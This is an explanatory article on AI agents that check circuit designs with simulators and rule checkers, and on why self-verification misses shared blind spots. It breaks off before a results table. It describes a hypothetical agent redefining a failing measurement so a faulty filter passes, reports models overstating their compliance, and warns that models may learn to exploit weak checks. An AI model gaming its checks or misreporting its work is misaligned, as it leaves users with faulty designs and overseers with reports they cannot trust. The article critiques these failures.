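# Simulators and design-rule checks as feedback for AI engineering agents, and the limits of self-verification

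## How an engineering agent uses simulators and rule checkers

Electronic design automation (EDA) is software for drawing, simulating and checking circuits before a factory makes them. Human engineers have relied on it for decades, and AI agents can use it too. An agent is a language model that uses tools in repeated steps and reads each result before taking the next step. In the feedback loop, the agent drafts a circuit, runs a check, reads the result and revises the draft. Self-verification means that the agent chooses and runs checks on its own work before submitting it.

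Without a simulator, a language model can only estimate how a circuit will behave, and the estimate may be badly wrong. Simulator feedback is useful because the simulator solves the circuit's equations and gives the same solution regardless of who entered the circuit. But it computes only the case described to it, and in self-verification the agent writes that description.

Suppose an agent must build a low-pass filter with a cutoff of 1 kHz, to sit between a sensor and the next stage of an instrument. A low-pass filter lets slow variations through and weakens fast ones. Its cutoff is the frequency at which the output has fallen to about 71% of its low-frequency level, a drop of 3 decibels (dB). One resistor and one capacitor are enough, and the agent starts with 10 kΩ and 10 nF.

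### What SPICE computes

SPICE is a family of programs that compute a circuit's voltages and currents from a netlist and from mathematical models of the components. A netlist is a text description of a circuit that lists its components and how they connect. For ngspice, an open-source member of the family, the agent's filter looks like this:

```
RC low-pass filter
V1 in 0 AC 1
R1 in out 10k
C1 out 0 10n
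.ac dec 100 10 100k
.meas ac fc when vdb(out)=-3
.end
```

The first line is a title. `V1` is a voltage source between the node `in` and ground, which is always node 0. `R1` runs from `in` to `out`, and `C1` from `out` to ground. The `.ac` line sweeps the frequency from 10 Hz to 100 kHz, and the `.meas` line measures the frequency at which the output crosses −3 dB. The source has an amplitude of 1 because the output then equals the circuit's gain, as the *Ngspice User’s Manual* (Vogt, Atkinson and colleagues, 2026) notes.

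The program works from Kirchhoff's laws, one of which states that the currents flowing into any junction add up to zero. At `out`, whatever current arrives through the resistor has to go into the capacitor. For a sine wave of frequency $f$ that condition gives

$$\frac{V_{\text{out}}}{V_{\text{in}}} = \frac{1}{1 + j\,2\pi f R C}, \qquad f_c = \frac{1}{2\pi R C}$$

where $j$ is the imaginary unit and $f_c$ the cutoff. With 10 kΩ and 10 nF the cutoff comes to about 1.59 kHz, and ngspice reports the same. Nobody needs a simulator for this circuit. Transistors and diodes are another matter, since their current does not rise in proportion to the voltage and a circuit full of them rarely has a tidy formula. There the program guesses the voltages, replaces each curve by its tangent, solves the resulting linear equations and repeats. By default ngspice stops when the node voltages settle to within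 0.1% or one microvolt, whichever is larger.

Most simulations use one of three kinds of analysis. Operating-point analysis finds the circuit's resting state under constant supplies, with ngspice treating capacitors as gaps and inductors as plain wire. AC analysis gives the frequency response, as in the filter example. It first finds the operating point and then treats every component as linear around it, so the results are valid only for small signals. For an amplifier with a gain of 1,000 and a 1 V input, AC analysis will report an output of 1,000 V even if the supply is 3.3 V. Transient analysis follows the circuit through time, and would show the same amplifier's output flattening out at the supply voltage. For the filter, it would show the output climbing to 63% of its final value in the first 0.1 ms after a step at the input. Ngspice has several other modes, including noise and distortion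 analysis, but the user has to request them and specify the sources.

A SPICE result that meets its target shows only that this netlist, with these component models and sources, produces these numbers. It doesn't cover anything the netlist omits or leaves at its default. Ngspice simulates at 27 °C by default, which may not suit an instrument kept outdoors in winter. The capacitor in the netlist has exactly its nominal value, while a real one with a 10% tolerance could put a 1 kHz cutoff anywhere from 0.91 to 1.11 kHz. Temperature and tolerance are both easy to simulate, but somebody has to think of including them.

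### What the rule checkers test

An electrical rule check (ERC) examines a schematic for faults such as unconnected pins or two outputs driving one wire, without solving circuit equations. In the talk *A Love Letter to... KiCAD ERC*, Redero describes the checker in KiCad, a free design program, as a set of heuristics and compares its messages to compiler warnings. Every pin has a declared type, such as input, output, power input or passive, and the checker looks at which types each wire connects. According to KiCad's documentation, ERC "does not detect all errors" and its quality depends on how carefully someone declared the pins.

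A circuit can pass ERC and still do the wrong thing. Swapping the filter's resistor and capacitor turns it into a high-pass filter, which blocks the low frequencies it should let through. ERC returns the same result for both versions because both parts have passive pins and every pin is connected. A single SPICE run would expose the swap, but with larger parts, simulation often misses this kind of error too. *DRCY* (Dumont, Herbert and colleagues, 2026), a paper on automated design review, gives the example of a microcontroller's reset pin. ERC can confirm that the pin connects to something, but not that it connects to the reset circuit in the manufacturer's datasheet.

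Redero's own mistakes, all of them on boards that went to manufacture, show where the line runs:

- A typing error in a label, `VDD-3V3` for `VDD_3V3`, left a processor without power. ERC can catch this when the stray label leaves a power pin with no source. Its check for similar names would not help, since that check compares only upper and lower case.
- A chip had the wrong footprint, the pattern of copper pads that receives the part. KiCad has a check for this and ships with it switched off.
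- The transmit and receive lines of a serial port were the wrong way round. ERC reports the fault if the transmit pins count as outputs, since two outputs then meet on one wire. In KiCad's standard library, by Redero's count, 282,556 pins are bidirectional and only 10,924 are outputs, so a good many swaps of this kind probably go through in silence.

An agent will constantly meet the ERC message "Input Power pin not driven by any Output Power pins", often on sound designs. If power enters the board through a connector, whose pins are passive, the checker finds no source. The standard fix is to attach a power flag, which KiCad describes as a symbol with a single output power pin. The flag marks the net as powered without supplying any power, so the error disappears whether or not the net has a supply. Redero shows a schematic in which the flag hides a real fault, an inline filtering part that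 no supply feeds.

A design-rule check (DRC) tests whether a layout obeys geometric manufacturing rules, such as minimum spacing between pieces of copper, minimum track width, the size of drilled holes, and the distance to the board's edge. The manufacturer's process engineers write the rules for chips, but the designer usually enters them for circuit boards. KiCad's *Inspecting a board* says the check tests a board against the requirements in the Board Setup dialog and tests that all pads connect as the netlist requires. If the manufacturer needs 0.15 mm between tracks and someone enters 0.10 mm, a board with 0.10 mm gaps passes.

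The design-rule checker doesn't enforce some settings that look like rules. A designer can assign a width of 1 mm to the tracks that carry power, and the routing tool will draw them at 1 mm. But according to KiCad's list of checks, the checker accepts a thinner track, down to the board-wide minimum, unless a custom rule also sets a limit for those tracks. A clean DRC means the factory can probably make the board, provided the limits are correct. It doesn't show whether the circuit works, so the accidental high-pass filter would pass as easily as the correct one.

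A layout-versus-schematic (LVS) check tests whether the circuit drawn in a layout matches its schematic. The program identifies the components and connections from the shapes in the layout, then compares them with the schematic's netlist. It can't detect errors in the schematic itself. If the schematic has the resistor and capacitor swapped, a layout with the same swap will pass.

Board tools have a counterpart, which KiCad calls schematic parity. This optional check compares the board with the schematic, and by default it reports a pad whose connection disagrees as a warning. On the command line, according to KiCad's reference manual, the check runs only if the user adds an option for it, and another option limits the report to errors. With the default settings, an agent that requests only errors will not see these mismatched pads.

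Parasitics are the resistances, capacitances and inductances that every physical layout has but the schematic leaves out. Real copper resists current, for example, and two neighbouring conductors form a small capacitor. Extraction software estimates these values from the layout and adds them to the netlist, and SPICE then simulates the circuit again with them included. Parasitics can determine whether a chip works, but they hardly matter on the filter board, where a stray 5 pF in parallel with a 15.9 nF capacitor would lower the cutoff by about 0.03%.

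In *The Era of Vibe Tapeout* (Yoshioka, 2026), agents designed an analogue-to-digital converter, a circuit that turns voltages into numbers. Its layout passed DRC and LVS, but some of its small capacitors had longer wiring than others, which raised the stray coupling per capacitor from 0.36 to as much as 0.67 femtofarads. The ratio of signal to noise and distortion fell from 66.0 dB in the schematic to 57.7 dB after extraction, below the specified 60 dB.

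Engineers check structures with finite element analysis. This method divides a part, such as a beam or a bracket, into many small pieces, writes approximate equations for each, and solves them together to find displacement and stress. The user supplies the shape, materials, loads and supports, and chooses how finely to divide the part.

### One turn of the loop

*PCBRouteAgent* (2026), a study of agents that lay copper tracks on circuit boards, describes the basic loop that many hardware-design systems share. The agent suggests a step, an engineering program reports on it, and the agent uses the report to choose its next step.

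For the filter, a turn begins when the agent writes the netlist to a file and issues a tool call, a command that runs ngspice on the file. The simulator finishes in a fraction of a second and prints a log, which includes a line giving the cutoff frequency, `fc`, as about 1,590 Hz. The software around the model, often called a harness, adds the log to the text the model reads next. The target is 1,000 Hz and cutoff frequency varies inversely with capacitance, so the agent multiplies 10 nF by 1.59, changes one line of the netlist to `C1 out 0 15.9n` and runs the simulation again. The log now shows 1.0 kHz, and the agent stops.

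Simulator errors are useful feedback too. ngspice requires every node in a circuit to have a path to ground for steady current, and it may never settle on a solution if the circuit is badly specified. According to Vogt and colleagues, most failures to find the operating point come from mistakes in connections, component values or model parameters, so the agent can check those first.

A tool's output has to be in a form that the model can read. In *SPICEAssistant*, Nau, Krummenauer and Zimmermann (2025) gave GPT-4o, now an old model, the raw output of power-supply simulations and asked for the ripple, the small leftover oscillation on the output voltage. For one waveform the right answer was 17 mV, but the model answered 113 mV from the list of numbers and 36 mV from a picture of the curve. Nau and colleagues therefore wrote small functions that compute the ripple, mean voltage or switching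 frequency from the waveform and give the model a single number.

Newer systems work the same way. In *TACS-RF* (2026), an agent designs high-frequency radio circuits, and its interface to the design software returns simulator logs, operating-point data and waveform measurements in machine-readable form.

Reducing a waveform to one number discards other information about it, so the choice of number matters. The settling-time function of Nau and colleagues finds the first moment at which the output reaches 90% of its steady value. A supply that overshoots to twice the intended voltage before settling, perhaps destroying whatever it powers, could score as well on this measure as one that rises smoothly. An agent needs a different function to detect overshoot.

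A rule checker returns a list of violations rather than measurements. For example, the command `kicad-cli pcb drc` followed by a file name checks a circuit board and writes a report. Each entry gives the rule, the severity, the objects involved and their coordinates in millimetres, so an agent that reads "Silkscreen clipped by solder mask" can find the printed text it has to move. The agent then runs the check again, partly because moving one object can put it too close to another.

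The report also lists excluded violations and ignored checks. A sample in KiCad's *ERC/DRC reports*, a late-2025 change to the program, includes one violation that the user had excluded with the comment "it'll be fine :)". The sample ends with a list of six ignored checks, including one for whether a drilled pad lies inside the area reserved for another part. The change added that list so people could judge the quality of the report. An agent that reads only the violation count at the top will not learn that those checks never ran.

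Turns are quick, which accounts for much of the method's appeal. In *From Prompt to Prototype* (Heinrichs, Moschner and colleagues, 2026), an agent designed a satellite-navigation antenna with its amplifier on one board. A circuit simulation took two to three seconds and a detailed simulation of the electromagnetic field took three to five minutes, so the agent could make hundreds of revisions. Yoshioka reports tens to hundreds of turns for the converter chip, where one turn might include layout and extraction and took between a few minutes and tens of minutes.

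### Engine, test setup and acceptance criterion

The filter now meets its specification in simulation, and it will not work in the instrument. The next stage has an input resistance of 10 kΩ to ground, and the agent's netlist left it out. With that load in place the two resistors divide the voltage, so even a very slow signal arrives at half its size. The capacitor, meanwhile, charges and discharges through both resistors in parallel, 5 kΩ in place of 10 kΩ:

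$$f_c = \frac{1}{2\pi \times 5\,\text{k}\Omega \times 15.9\,\text{nF}} \approx 2.0\ \text{kHz}$$

The cutoff has doubled and the gain has halved. Ngspice correctly calculated a cutoff of 1.0 kHz for the unloaded filter, but the check missed the effect of the load. Rerunning the simulation with finer frequency steps or tighter numerical tolerances would still return 1.0 kHz.

Any check can be divided into three parts. The engine is the program that computes. The test setup, or testbench, consists of the inputs, loads, operating conditions and measurements. The acceptance criterion is the result that counts as a pass. The engine is independent of the agent, because the agent's beliefs about filters cannot change how ngspice solves Kirchhoff's laws. The test setup and acceptance criterion are often not independent, because the agent derives them from the same reading of the task that produced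 the design. An agent that overlooked the next stage when it chose the capacitor is likely to overlook it again when it writes the test netlist.

The division looks different for each tool.

| Check | What the engine computes | Test setup | Acceptance criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPICE | Voltages and currents | Sources, loads, temperature, type of analysis, measurements | Target values, from the specification or from the agent |
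| ERC | Conflicts between pin types | Declared pin types, power flags, which checks are on | No errors at the chosen severity |
| DRC | Distances and widths in the layout | Which checks are on | Limits from the manufacturer, or whatever someone entered |
| LVS | The circuit that the layout forms | The schematic that serves as reference, often the agent's own | A match |
| Finite element analysis | Displacement and stress | Loads, supports, materials, fineness of the division | A limit on stress or movement |

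DRC for a chip is the check an agent can influence least, because the manufacturer supplies the limits along with the process. SPICE leaves the agent the most freedom, since whoever writes the input file decides almost everything except how the equations are solved.

KiCad comes with dozens of rule checks, which catch many mistakes the engineer never thought about, but only if the people who wrote the rules thought of them. Those people could not anticipate that this particular filter would feed a 10 kΩ input. Dumont and colleagues argue that ERC, DRC and simulation catch only problems the engineer has already anticipated, which goes a little too far for the rule checkers.

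A good test setup doesn't make up for a poor pass criterion. Suppose the agent remembers the load, adds it to the netlist and runs the original measurement. The gain now starts at −6 dB and only falls from there, so it never crosses −3 dB and the measurement fails. The agent could take this as a sign that the signal has been halved. It could also decide that the measurement was badly written, redefine the cutoff as 3 dB below the filter's own low-frequency level (the textbook definition) and raise the capacitor to 31.8 nF. The simulator then reports a cutoff of 1.0 kHz with the load attached, but the signal is still halved. The specification doesn't say whether that loss is acceptable. A separate amplifier between the filter and the next stage would preserve both the cutoff and the gain, but the revised check gives the agent no reason to add one.

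Tools that are independent of the agent can also be wrong. In Yoshioka's experiment, an extraction of the converter's layout first gave 67.0 dB, well above the required 60 dB, but the same layout later came out at 57.7 dB. The open-source extraction flow had counted capacitance between two signal wires as capacitance to ground, so the netlist simulated in SPICE omitted the coupling that degraded the converter. The result was a false pass, in which a check accepts a faulty design. Finding the error took a separate supervising agent, which recomputed results from raw data, and a required investigation of the layout's losses. Such tool errors seem rarer than mistakes in the test setup, but an agent that trusts every tool's output has no way to catch them.

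A person can write the specification and acceptance criteria instead of leaving them to the agent. In Yoshioka's experiment, a human set both from outside the loop. Heinrichs and colleagues put their acceptance criteria in the first prompt: all specifications met in simulation, clean ERC and DRC, a visual inspection of the layout and complete manufacturing files. These criteria also determined when the agent's loop could stop.

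The agent still built the test setup itself. Its simulation of the amplifier modeled one junction between tracks as a crossing, but on the board the tracks met in a T. A junction's shape affects the signal at satellite navigation frequencies, so the simulated circuit differed slightly from the one drawn on the board. An automatic comparison covered all 75 nodes of the design but missed the mismatch, because a netlist records which pins connect and not the shape of the copper between them. An engineer noticed the T by looking at the design.

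## What probability theory says about checking one's own work

The filter passed its simulation but would have failed in the instrument, because the agent left the load out of both the design and the test. How far an engineer should trust such a pass depends on three probabilities: the chance $p$ that a draft is correct before any check, the chance $a$ that a correct draft passes, and the chance $b$ that a faulty draft passes.

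### How much a pass is worth

Of all drafts, a fraction $pa$ are correct and pass, and a fraction $(1-p)b$ are faulty and pass. The chance that an accepted draft is correct is therefore

$$P(\text{correct}\mid\text{pass}) = \frac{pa}{pa + (1-p)\,b}$$

By Bayes' theorem, if a check can only pass or fail a draft, a pass multiplies the odds that the draft is correct by $a/b$, where $a$ is the chance that a correct draft passes and $b$ is the chance that a faulty one does. The odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. If faulty drafts pass as often as correct ones, a pass leaves the odds unchanged, however precisely the engine computes.

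A check can miss a fault by chance. A simulation that tries random component values within their tolerances may skip the one combination that fails, and another run might find it. Other faults get through every time, because neither the test setup nor the acceptance criterion bears on them. Ten thousand simulations of a filter without its load will not show how the load affects it. These faults make up the check's blind spot. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), on AI agents in economic theory, mentions both problems: a numerical check that confirms a claim only for the single random seed it ran with, and a flawed lemma that proposer and verifier share.

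Let $s$ be the share of faulty drafts that fall in the blind spot, and $b_0$ the rate at which the check misses the rest. Then

$$b = s + (1-s)\,b_0$$

Suppose, for illustration, that 60% of drafts are correct, correct drafts always pass, 30% of faulty drafts fall in the blind spot, and the check misses 10% of the other faulty drafts. Then $p = 0.6$, $a = 1$, $s = 0.3$ and $b_0 = 0.1$, which gives $b = 0.37$. Out of 100 drafts, 60 are correct and pass. Of the 40 faulty ones, 12 pass because they are in the blind spot, 2.8 pass by chance, and the check catches 25.2. The check accepts 74.8 drafts, of which 60, or 80.2%, are correct.

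The pass has raised confidence from 60% to 80.2%, a useful gain, but about one in five accepted designs is still faulty. Most of these pass because of the blind spot. Halving $b_0$, say by simulating more combinations of component values, would raise confidence only to 81.7%, while halving $s$ would raise it to 86.5%.

### Redrawing, repairing and checking again

An agent can discard a draft that fails the check and write another. With the same figures, 74.8% of tasks have an accepted design after one attempt, 93.6% after two and 98.4% after three. But each new draft has the same chance of being correct and faces the same check, with the same error rates, so 80.2% of accepted designs are correct no matter how many attempts they took. If the agent keeps trying until every task has an accepted design, the number of correct designs per 100 tasks rises from 60 to about 80, and the number of faulty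 designs that someone may build rises from about 15 to about 20.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan demonstrated this limit on short programming problems in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024). They had models of various strengths write solutions, accepted those that passed the ordinary tests of two benchmarks, and then ran more thorough hidden tests on the accepted ones. Weaker models produced more solutions that passed the ordinary tests but failed the hidden ones. For some of these models, accepted solutions were correct less often than a single unchecked attempt by GPT-4o, so no number of attempts could have raised their accuracy to GPT-4o's.

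Repairing rejected drafts produces more correct designs than replacing them with fresh drafts, because a fresh draft may have a fault the check can't detect. If the agent perfectly repairs every fault the check detects, all 25.2 rejected drafts become correct, and 85.2 of the 100 final designs are correct.

The agent can also run more checks. If each check independently misses a visible fault with probability $b_0$, but all share a blind spot that hides a fault with probability $s$, then a faulty draft passes $k$ checks with probability $s + (1-s)\,b_0^k$. As $k$ grows, this probability approaches $s$.

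| Strategy | Correct after one check | Correct after unlimited checks with the same blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Accept a draft that passes, or redraw until one does | 80.2% | 83.3% |
| Repair every detected fault perfectly | 85.2% | 88.0% |

The second check raises the probability from 80.2% to 83.0%, and further checks can add very little. Treating the two checks as independent would mean using 0.37 twice, which gives 91.6%. That figure would be right if the second check were equally powerful and its blind spot were unrelated to the first's.

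*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes a rule that a person reviewing a language model's claims can use to combine the results of several checks. Each passed check multiplies a running evidence value by $1/q$, where $q$ is an upper bound on the probability that the check passes a false claim. The reviewer accepts the claim once the value reaches $1/\delta$, which limits the probability of accepting a false claim to at most $\delta$. For $\delta = 5\%$ the threshold is 20, and passing four independent checks with $q = 0.37$ is enough to reach it.

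The bound has to take earlier passes into account, and a shared blind spot makes later passes weaker evidence. A faulty draft that has passed once is probably in the blind spot, so in the worked example it has an 83% chance of passing the second check and, if it does, a 98% chance of passing the third. The evidence value is 2.70 after one pass, 3.26 after two and 3.33 after three, and it stays there with further passes.

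### When the assumptions fail

The worked figures assume that every draft has the same chance of being correct, that fresh drafts are independent of each other, and that correct drafts always pass. They also assume that the blind spot stays the same size and that repairs introduce no new faults. Most of these assumptions fail in real engineering, which usually makes results worse than the figures suggest.

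Tasks differ in difficulty, so a solution that passes only after repeated attempts is less likely to be correct. Stroebl and colleagues modeled this with values they had measured for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. On each attempt, it solved easy tasks, 58% of the total, with a probability of 87% and hard tasks with a probability of 13%. The tests accepted a quarter of faulty solutions. With these values, 84% of the solutions that pass on the first attempt are correct, but only 58% of those that first pass on the second attempt and 42% on the third. Most easy tasks pass early, so the remaining tasks are mostly hard ones, where a pass is more likely to be false. If the model retries until every task has a passing solution, about 72% of those solutions are correct.

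*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) reports the same trend in mathematics. Human experts re-examined solutions that an automatic verifier had accepted and found a larger share of false passes among problems that had needed more attempts. AI judges underestimated the verifier's errors. A circuit that passed on the agent's twentieth fresh draft therefore deserves more suspicion than one that passed on the first.

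A false pass can also ruin a batch of boards. Stroebl and colleagues found that if a faulty solution does four times as much harm as a correct one does good, the best number of attempts is five or fewer for each of the four models they plotted, even when computing is free.

The repair assumption can fail in either direction. An agent that redefines the filter's cutoff to suit the measurement moves a visible fault into the blind spot. But a strange result can also make an agent reconsider the test. If the agent learns something new about the task, it can shrink $s$ as well, so perfect repair is not an upper limit on what it can achieve.

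### Programs that failed together

If errors in a design and in its test were independent, $s$ would be small whenever errors were rare. Software engineers once hoped to get that independence through N-version programming, in which separate teams each write a program from the same specification. The system runs all the programs and uses the majority answer. If two programs each fail independently on one input in a thousand, they fail together on one input in a million.

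Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why this hope was too optimistic. Their model gives each input $x$ a number $\theta(x)$, the chance that a program fails on it when a randomly chosen team has written the program. Some inputs are harder to handle than others, so $\theta$ varies. Two teams work separately, but they face the same inputs, and the chance that both programs fail is the average of $\theta^2$:

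$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta^2] = \left(E[\theta]\right)^2 + \operatorname{Var}(\theta)$$

If failures were independent, the probability that two programs both fail on an input would be the square of the average failure probability. The actual probability is higher by the variance in failure probability across inputs, which is zero only if every input is equally hard. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that programs are written separately, 1% of inputs are tricky, half of all programs fail on each tricky input, and no program fails on anything else. The average program then fails on 0.5% of inputs. If failures were independent, two programs would both fail on 25 inputs per million, but they actually both fail on 2,500.

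Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) reports the best-known experimental test of this assumption. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, for a simplified anti-missile system that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 randomly generated acceptance tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million further inputs and compared the results with those of a trusted reference program.

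Six of the programs never failed, and the other 21 each succeeded on more than 99% of the inputs. But on some inputs, eight programs failed at once. If failures were independent, this would happen in only about one in 50,000 repetitions of the whole experiment, even if all 21 programs had failed on a full 1% of inputs. When Knight and Leveson asked the students which parts of the problem they had found hardest, the answers were surprisingly similar.

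Advocates of the method had also proposed using it for testing, by writing two programs, running both on many inputs, and treating an output as correct whenever they agree. Knight and Leveson pointed out that this relies on the same assumption of independence. An agent that compares its circuit with its own calculation of what the circuit should do is using a version of this test. If both are based on the same misreading of the task, they can agree and the faulty design will pass.

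Supporters of N-version programming criticized the experiment, and Knight and Leveson published a reply. A follow-up by Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor differences in the development environment would do little to reduce the faults that cause correlated failures. Larger differences can help. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* extends Eckhardt and Lee's model to teams that use different methods. Each method has its own pattern of hard inputs, and a covariance replaces the variance in the model. The covariance is small if the patterns have little in common, and it can be negative if the inputs that are hard for one method are easy for the other.

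Language models have made extra versions of a program easy to produce, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that people have begun to generate many from a single specification. If one model writes them all, there is less reason to assume that they fail independently than there was for programs written by 27 students.

### Models that check their own answers

Early research on self-correction studied a harder case than an agent with a simulator, because the model had no outside tool and had to run the test as well as devise it. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked models a question, told them to review their answer, and then asked the question again with the review included. On school arithmetic problems, two rounds of this lowered GPT-4's accuracy from 95.5% to 89.0%. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell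 only from 75.9% to 74.7% on arithmetic, but from 75.8% to 41.8% on multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge.

Earlier papers had reported gains from the same procedure, but Huang and colleagues found that some of these gains came from using the answer key to decide when the model should stop. With the answer key, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose to 84.3% on the arithmetic questions and 89.7% on the multiple-choice questions. Without it, GPT-3.5 changed correct arithmetic answers to wrong ones more often than it changed wrong answers to correct ones. In the notation above, $a$ was below 1, and the loop replaced some of the correct drafts it rejected with wrong answers.

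Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, compared GPT-4's checks of its own answers with those of sound checkers, small programs that accept only correct answers. The puzzles were combining four numbers to make 24, colouring a graph so that no two connected points share a colour, and planning how to stack blocks. A "mystery" version of the stacking puzzle replaced the familiar names with obscure ones. Each loop of answering and checking could run for up to 15 rounds.

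| Puzzle | One attempt | GPT-4 checks itself | Sound checker replies only right or wrong | Sound checker, 15 fresh attempts, no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make 24 | 5% | 3% | 36% | 28% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 38% | 40% |
| Block stacking | 40% | 55% | 60% | 68% |
| Mystery block stacking | 4% | 0% | 10% | 9% |

Self-checking worsened results on three of the four puzzles. In a separate test of graph colouring, GPT-4 passed only 25 of 382 faulty solutions, but it also rejected 113 of 118 correct ones. Of the 30 colourings it accepted, 5 were correct (17%), compared with 24% of the whole set, so a pass from GPT-4 was slight evidence that the colouring was wrong. On ordinary block stacking, it rejected only about 15% of correct plans, and self-checking improved results.

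With a sound checker, fresh attempts without feedback did about as well as attempts that followed a right-or-wrong verdict. More detailed feedback made a large difference only on ordinary block stacking, where naming the first error raised the score to 87%. Most of the benefit came from making many guesses and reliably recognising a good one.

An agent with SPICE falls between these two arrangements. The simulator is as sound as the puzzle checkers, but those checkers were also built to test the right property, whereas the agent writes its own test setup.

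Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, surveyed the conflicting results on self-correction. They concluded that models could use reliable feedback well enough, and that the main difficulty was producing it. Prompting alone had not yielded convincing self-correction on general tasks. Many apparent successes relied on access to the correct answers or began with a needlessly weak prompt, which left easy mistakes to fix. Self-correction did work when an outside tool such as a code interpreter gave reliable feedback, or when an answer was much easier to check than to produce. For example, a model can check each name separately in a list of politicians born in New York. Training on large numbers of worked corrections also helped.

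Later models also differ from earlier ones mainly in their training. In a section added after the survey's first publication, Kamoi and colleagues point to o1, a 2024 model that OpenAI trained to recognise its mistakes and refine its approach. The training used reinforcement learning, a method that rewards successful attempts. The accuracies that Huang and Stechly measured are therefore out of date as a guide to how well a current model reviews its own arithmetic. Better training can raise $p$ and $a$ and lower $b_0$, but it lowers $s$ only if the model also gets better at noticing what it has left out.

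A more recent result suggests that self-assessment is still unreliable in some settings. Tang (2026), in *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation*, gave 11 models programming tasks with explicit engineering constraints, such as a ban on a certain library, and scored the code with fixed rules. The models met conventional constraints more than 99% of the time. Failures clustered where a constraint went against a model's usual way of writing code, and the models overestimated their compliance in their own reports. Some stated a constraint correctly in the plan and then broke it in the code.

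### Errors that different models share

How much it helps to have another model check the work depends on whether that model makes different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied this with more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, with 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. On another, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

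Models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture agreed more on their errors. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Kim and colleagues also had some models grade others. The graders overrated models weaker than themselves because they falsely passed wrong answers they would have given too.

The 60% counts only questions that both models got wrong, so it is not a value for $s$. If a checker also erred on half of the designer's mistakes (an invented figure) and chose the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases, it would share 30% of the designer's mistakes. Random choice is also a low standard of comparison, since some wrong options are more tempting than others. The answer key may be wrong too. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) looked at questions that all 37 of its models had answered "wrongly". On a handful, all or nearly all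 the models had picked the same option because the test itself was flawed.

In *Grading the Graders*, Yin (2026) argues that an answer from another language model is external but not independent, and ranks it no higher than a model's report about itself. That ranking is too harsh, because errors that overlap by 60% still differ by 40%. In an experiment in Song's *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), adding a reviewer from another company found more planted errors than a second review by the same model. A second model can catch some of the errors the first one misses, but fewer than one might expect from the fact that a different company made it.

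The link between accuracy and shared errors also affects how much a pass raises confidence as models improve. If a designer is right 90% of the time and the other figures stay the same, a pass raises confidence to 96.1%. If its rarer mistakes are also harder to catch, so that $s$ is 0.6 instead of 0.3, a pass raises confidence only to 93.4%. The final design is still more likely to be correct than the weaker designer's, but the check adds less confidence.

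### Training on what the tests accept

False passes can end up in training data. Developers often have one model write programming problems, solutions and tests, then train another model on the solutions that pass. Stroebl and colleagues warn that a model trained with feedback from an imperfect check may learn to exploit the check's weaknesses.

Gureja, Tommasone and colleagues (2025), in *Verification Limits Code LLM Training*, call the resulting limit a verification ceiling, meaning that the training data can be only as good as the tests that select it. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model, small by current standards, on sets of 70,000 machine-written solutions, each set selected by different tests, along with a fixed supply of other material. They then measured how often the trained model solved new problems at the first attempt.

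Better tests raised the trained model's score. Compared with showing the test writer only the problem, showing it a candidate solution and asking for tests of unusual inputs and neglected logic added 3 percentage points. Showing it several candidates and asking for tests that at least one of them would fail added another percentage point.

Requiring solutions to pass two tests of the same kind instead of one raised the score by 3 points, but the score fell when more than two were required. Machine-written tests are sometimes wrong, and a wrong test rejects correct solutions. To use an invented figure, if each test independently rejected 10% of correct solutions, four tests would reject 34% of them. In the experiment, stricter filtering removed a disproportionate share of the harder problems, as rated by another model. This loss mattered because a training set weighted towards hard problems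 beat one weighted towards easy problems by 6 points, even when solutions had to pass only 60% of the tests.

Gureja and colleagues don't conclude that developers should drop the tests. On the same set of problems, training on correct solutions beat training on incorrect ones by 3 points. Lowering the pass mark helped only when the tests were thorough, and with the simplest tests it made the trained model worse. Using tests from several models improved results in C++ and Java, even with the number and complexity of the tests held constant. That fits the probability model, in which a differently built test can reduce $s$, whereas another test of the same kind reduces $b_0$ but not $s$, and may also lower $a$.

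## Controlled tests of circuit-simulation feedback

To measure what a simulator adds, researchers can give one model the same design problems with and without SPICE and count the designs that meet the specification, but few have done so. Most recent agents for analogue circuits, which handle continuously varying voltages rather than ones and zeros, run a simulator in the loop. *AgenticSizing* (2026) lists closed-loop simulation as a common feature of the systems it reviews. Published comparisons therefore tend to be between agents that all use a simulator. *AnalogSAGE* (2025), for example, reports a pass rate ten times that of existing frameworks on ten amplifier problems, but its agents also differ in their memory and in how they explore circuits, so the ratio is weak evidence about the effect of feedback.

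The clearest test with and without SPICE still comes from Nau and colleagues, whose waveform-reading functions came up earlier.

### Power supplies with and without SPICE

A switched-mode power supply converts one DC voltage to another by switching a transistor on and off rapidly and smoothing the result with an inductor and a capacitor. Engineers usually start from the example circuit in a controller chip's datasheet and adapt it. Nau and colleagues gave GPT-4o the same task. For each question, it received a reference netlist and a request, such as a certain output voltage or ripple, and had to return an altered netlist.

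The 256 questions cover three circuits: an idealised step-down converter, a circuit around the LTC3419 controller, and a larger one around the LTC7802. In 224 of the questions, the model has to reach a numerical target, generally to within 5%. The other 32 require a change in the wiring, for instance to put the chip into another operating mode. Some questions are very easy, such as setting the supply voltage to a given value, while others need several formulas and changes to several components.

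The model could run LTspice, a free simulator, through the reading functions, choosing which ones to call and how often. In some set-ups it could also search the chip's datasheet. The table shows the share of questions it solved.

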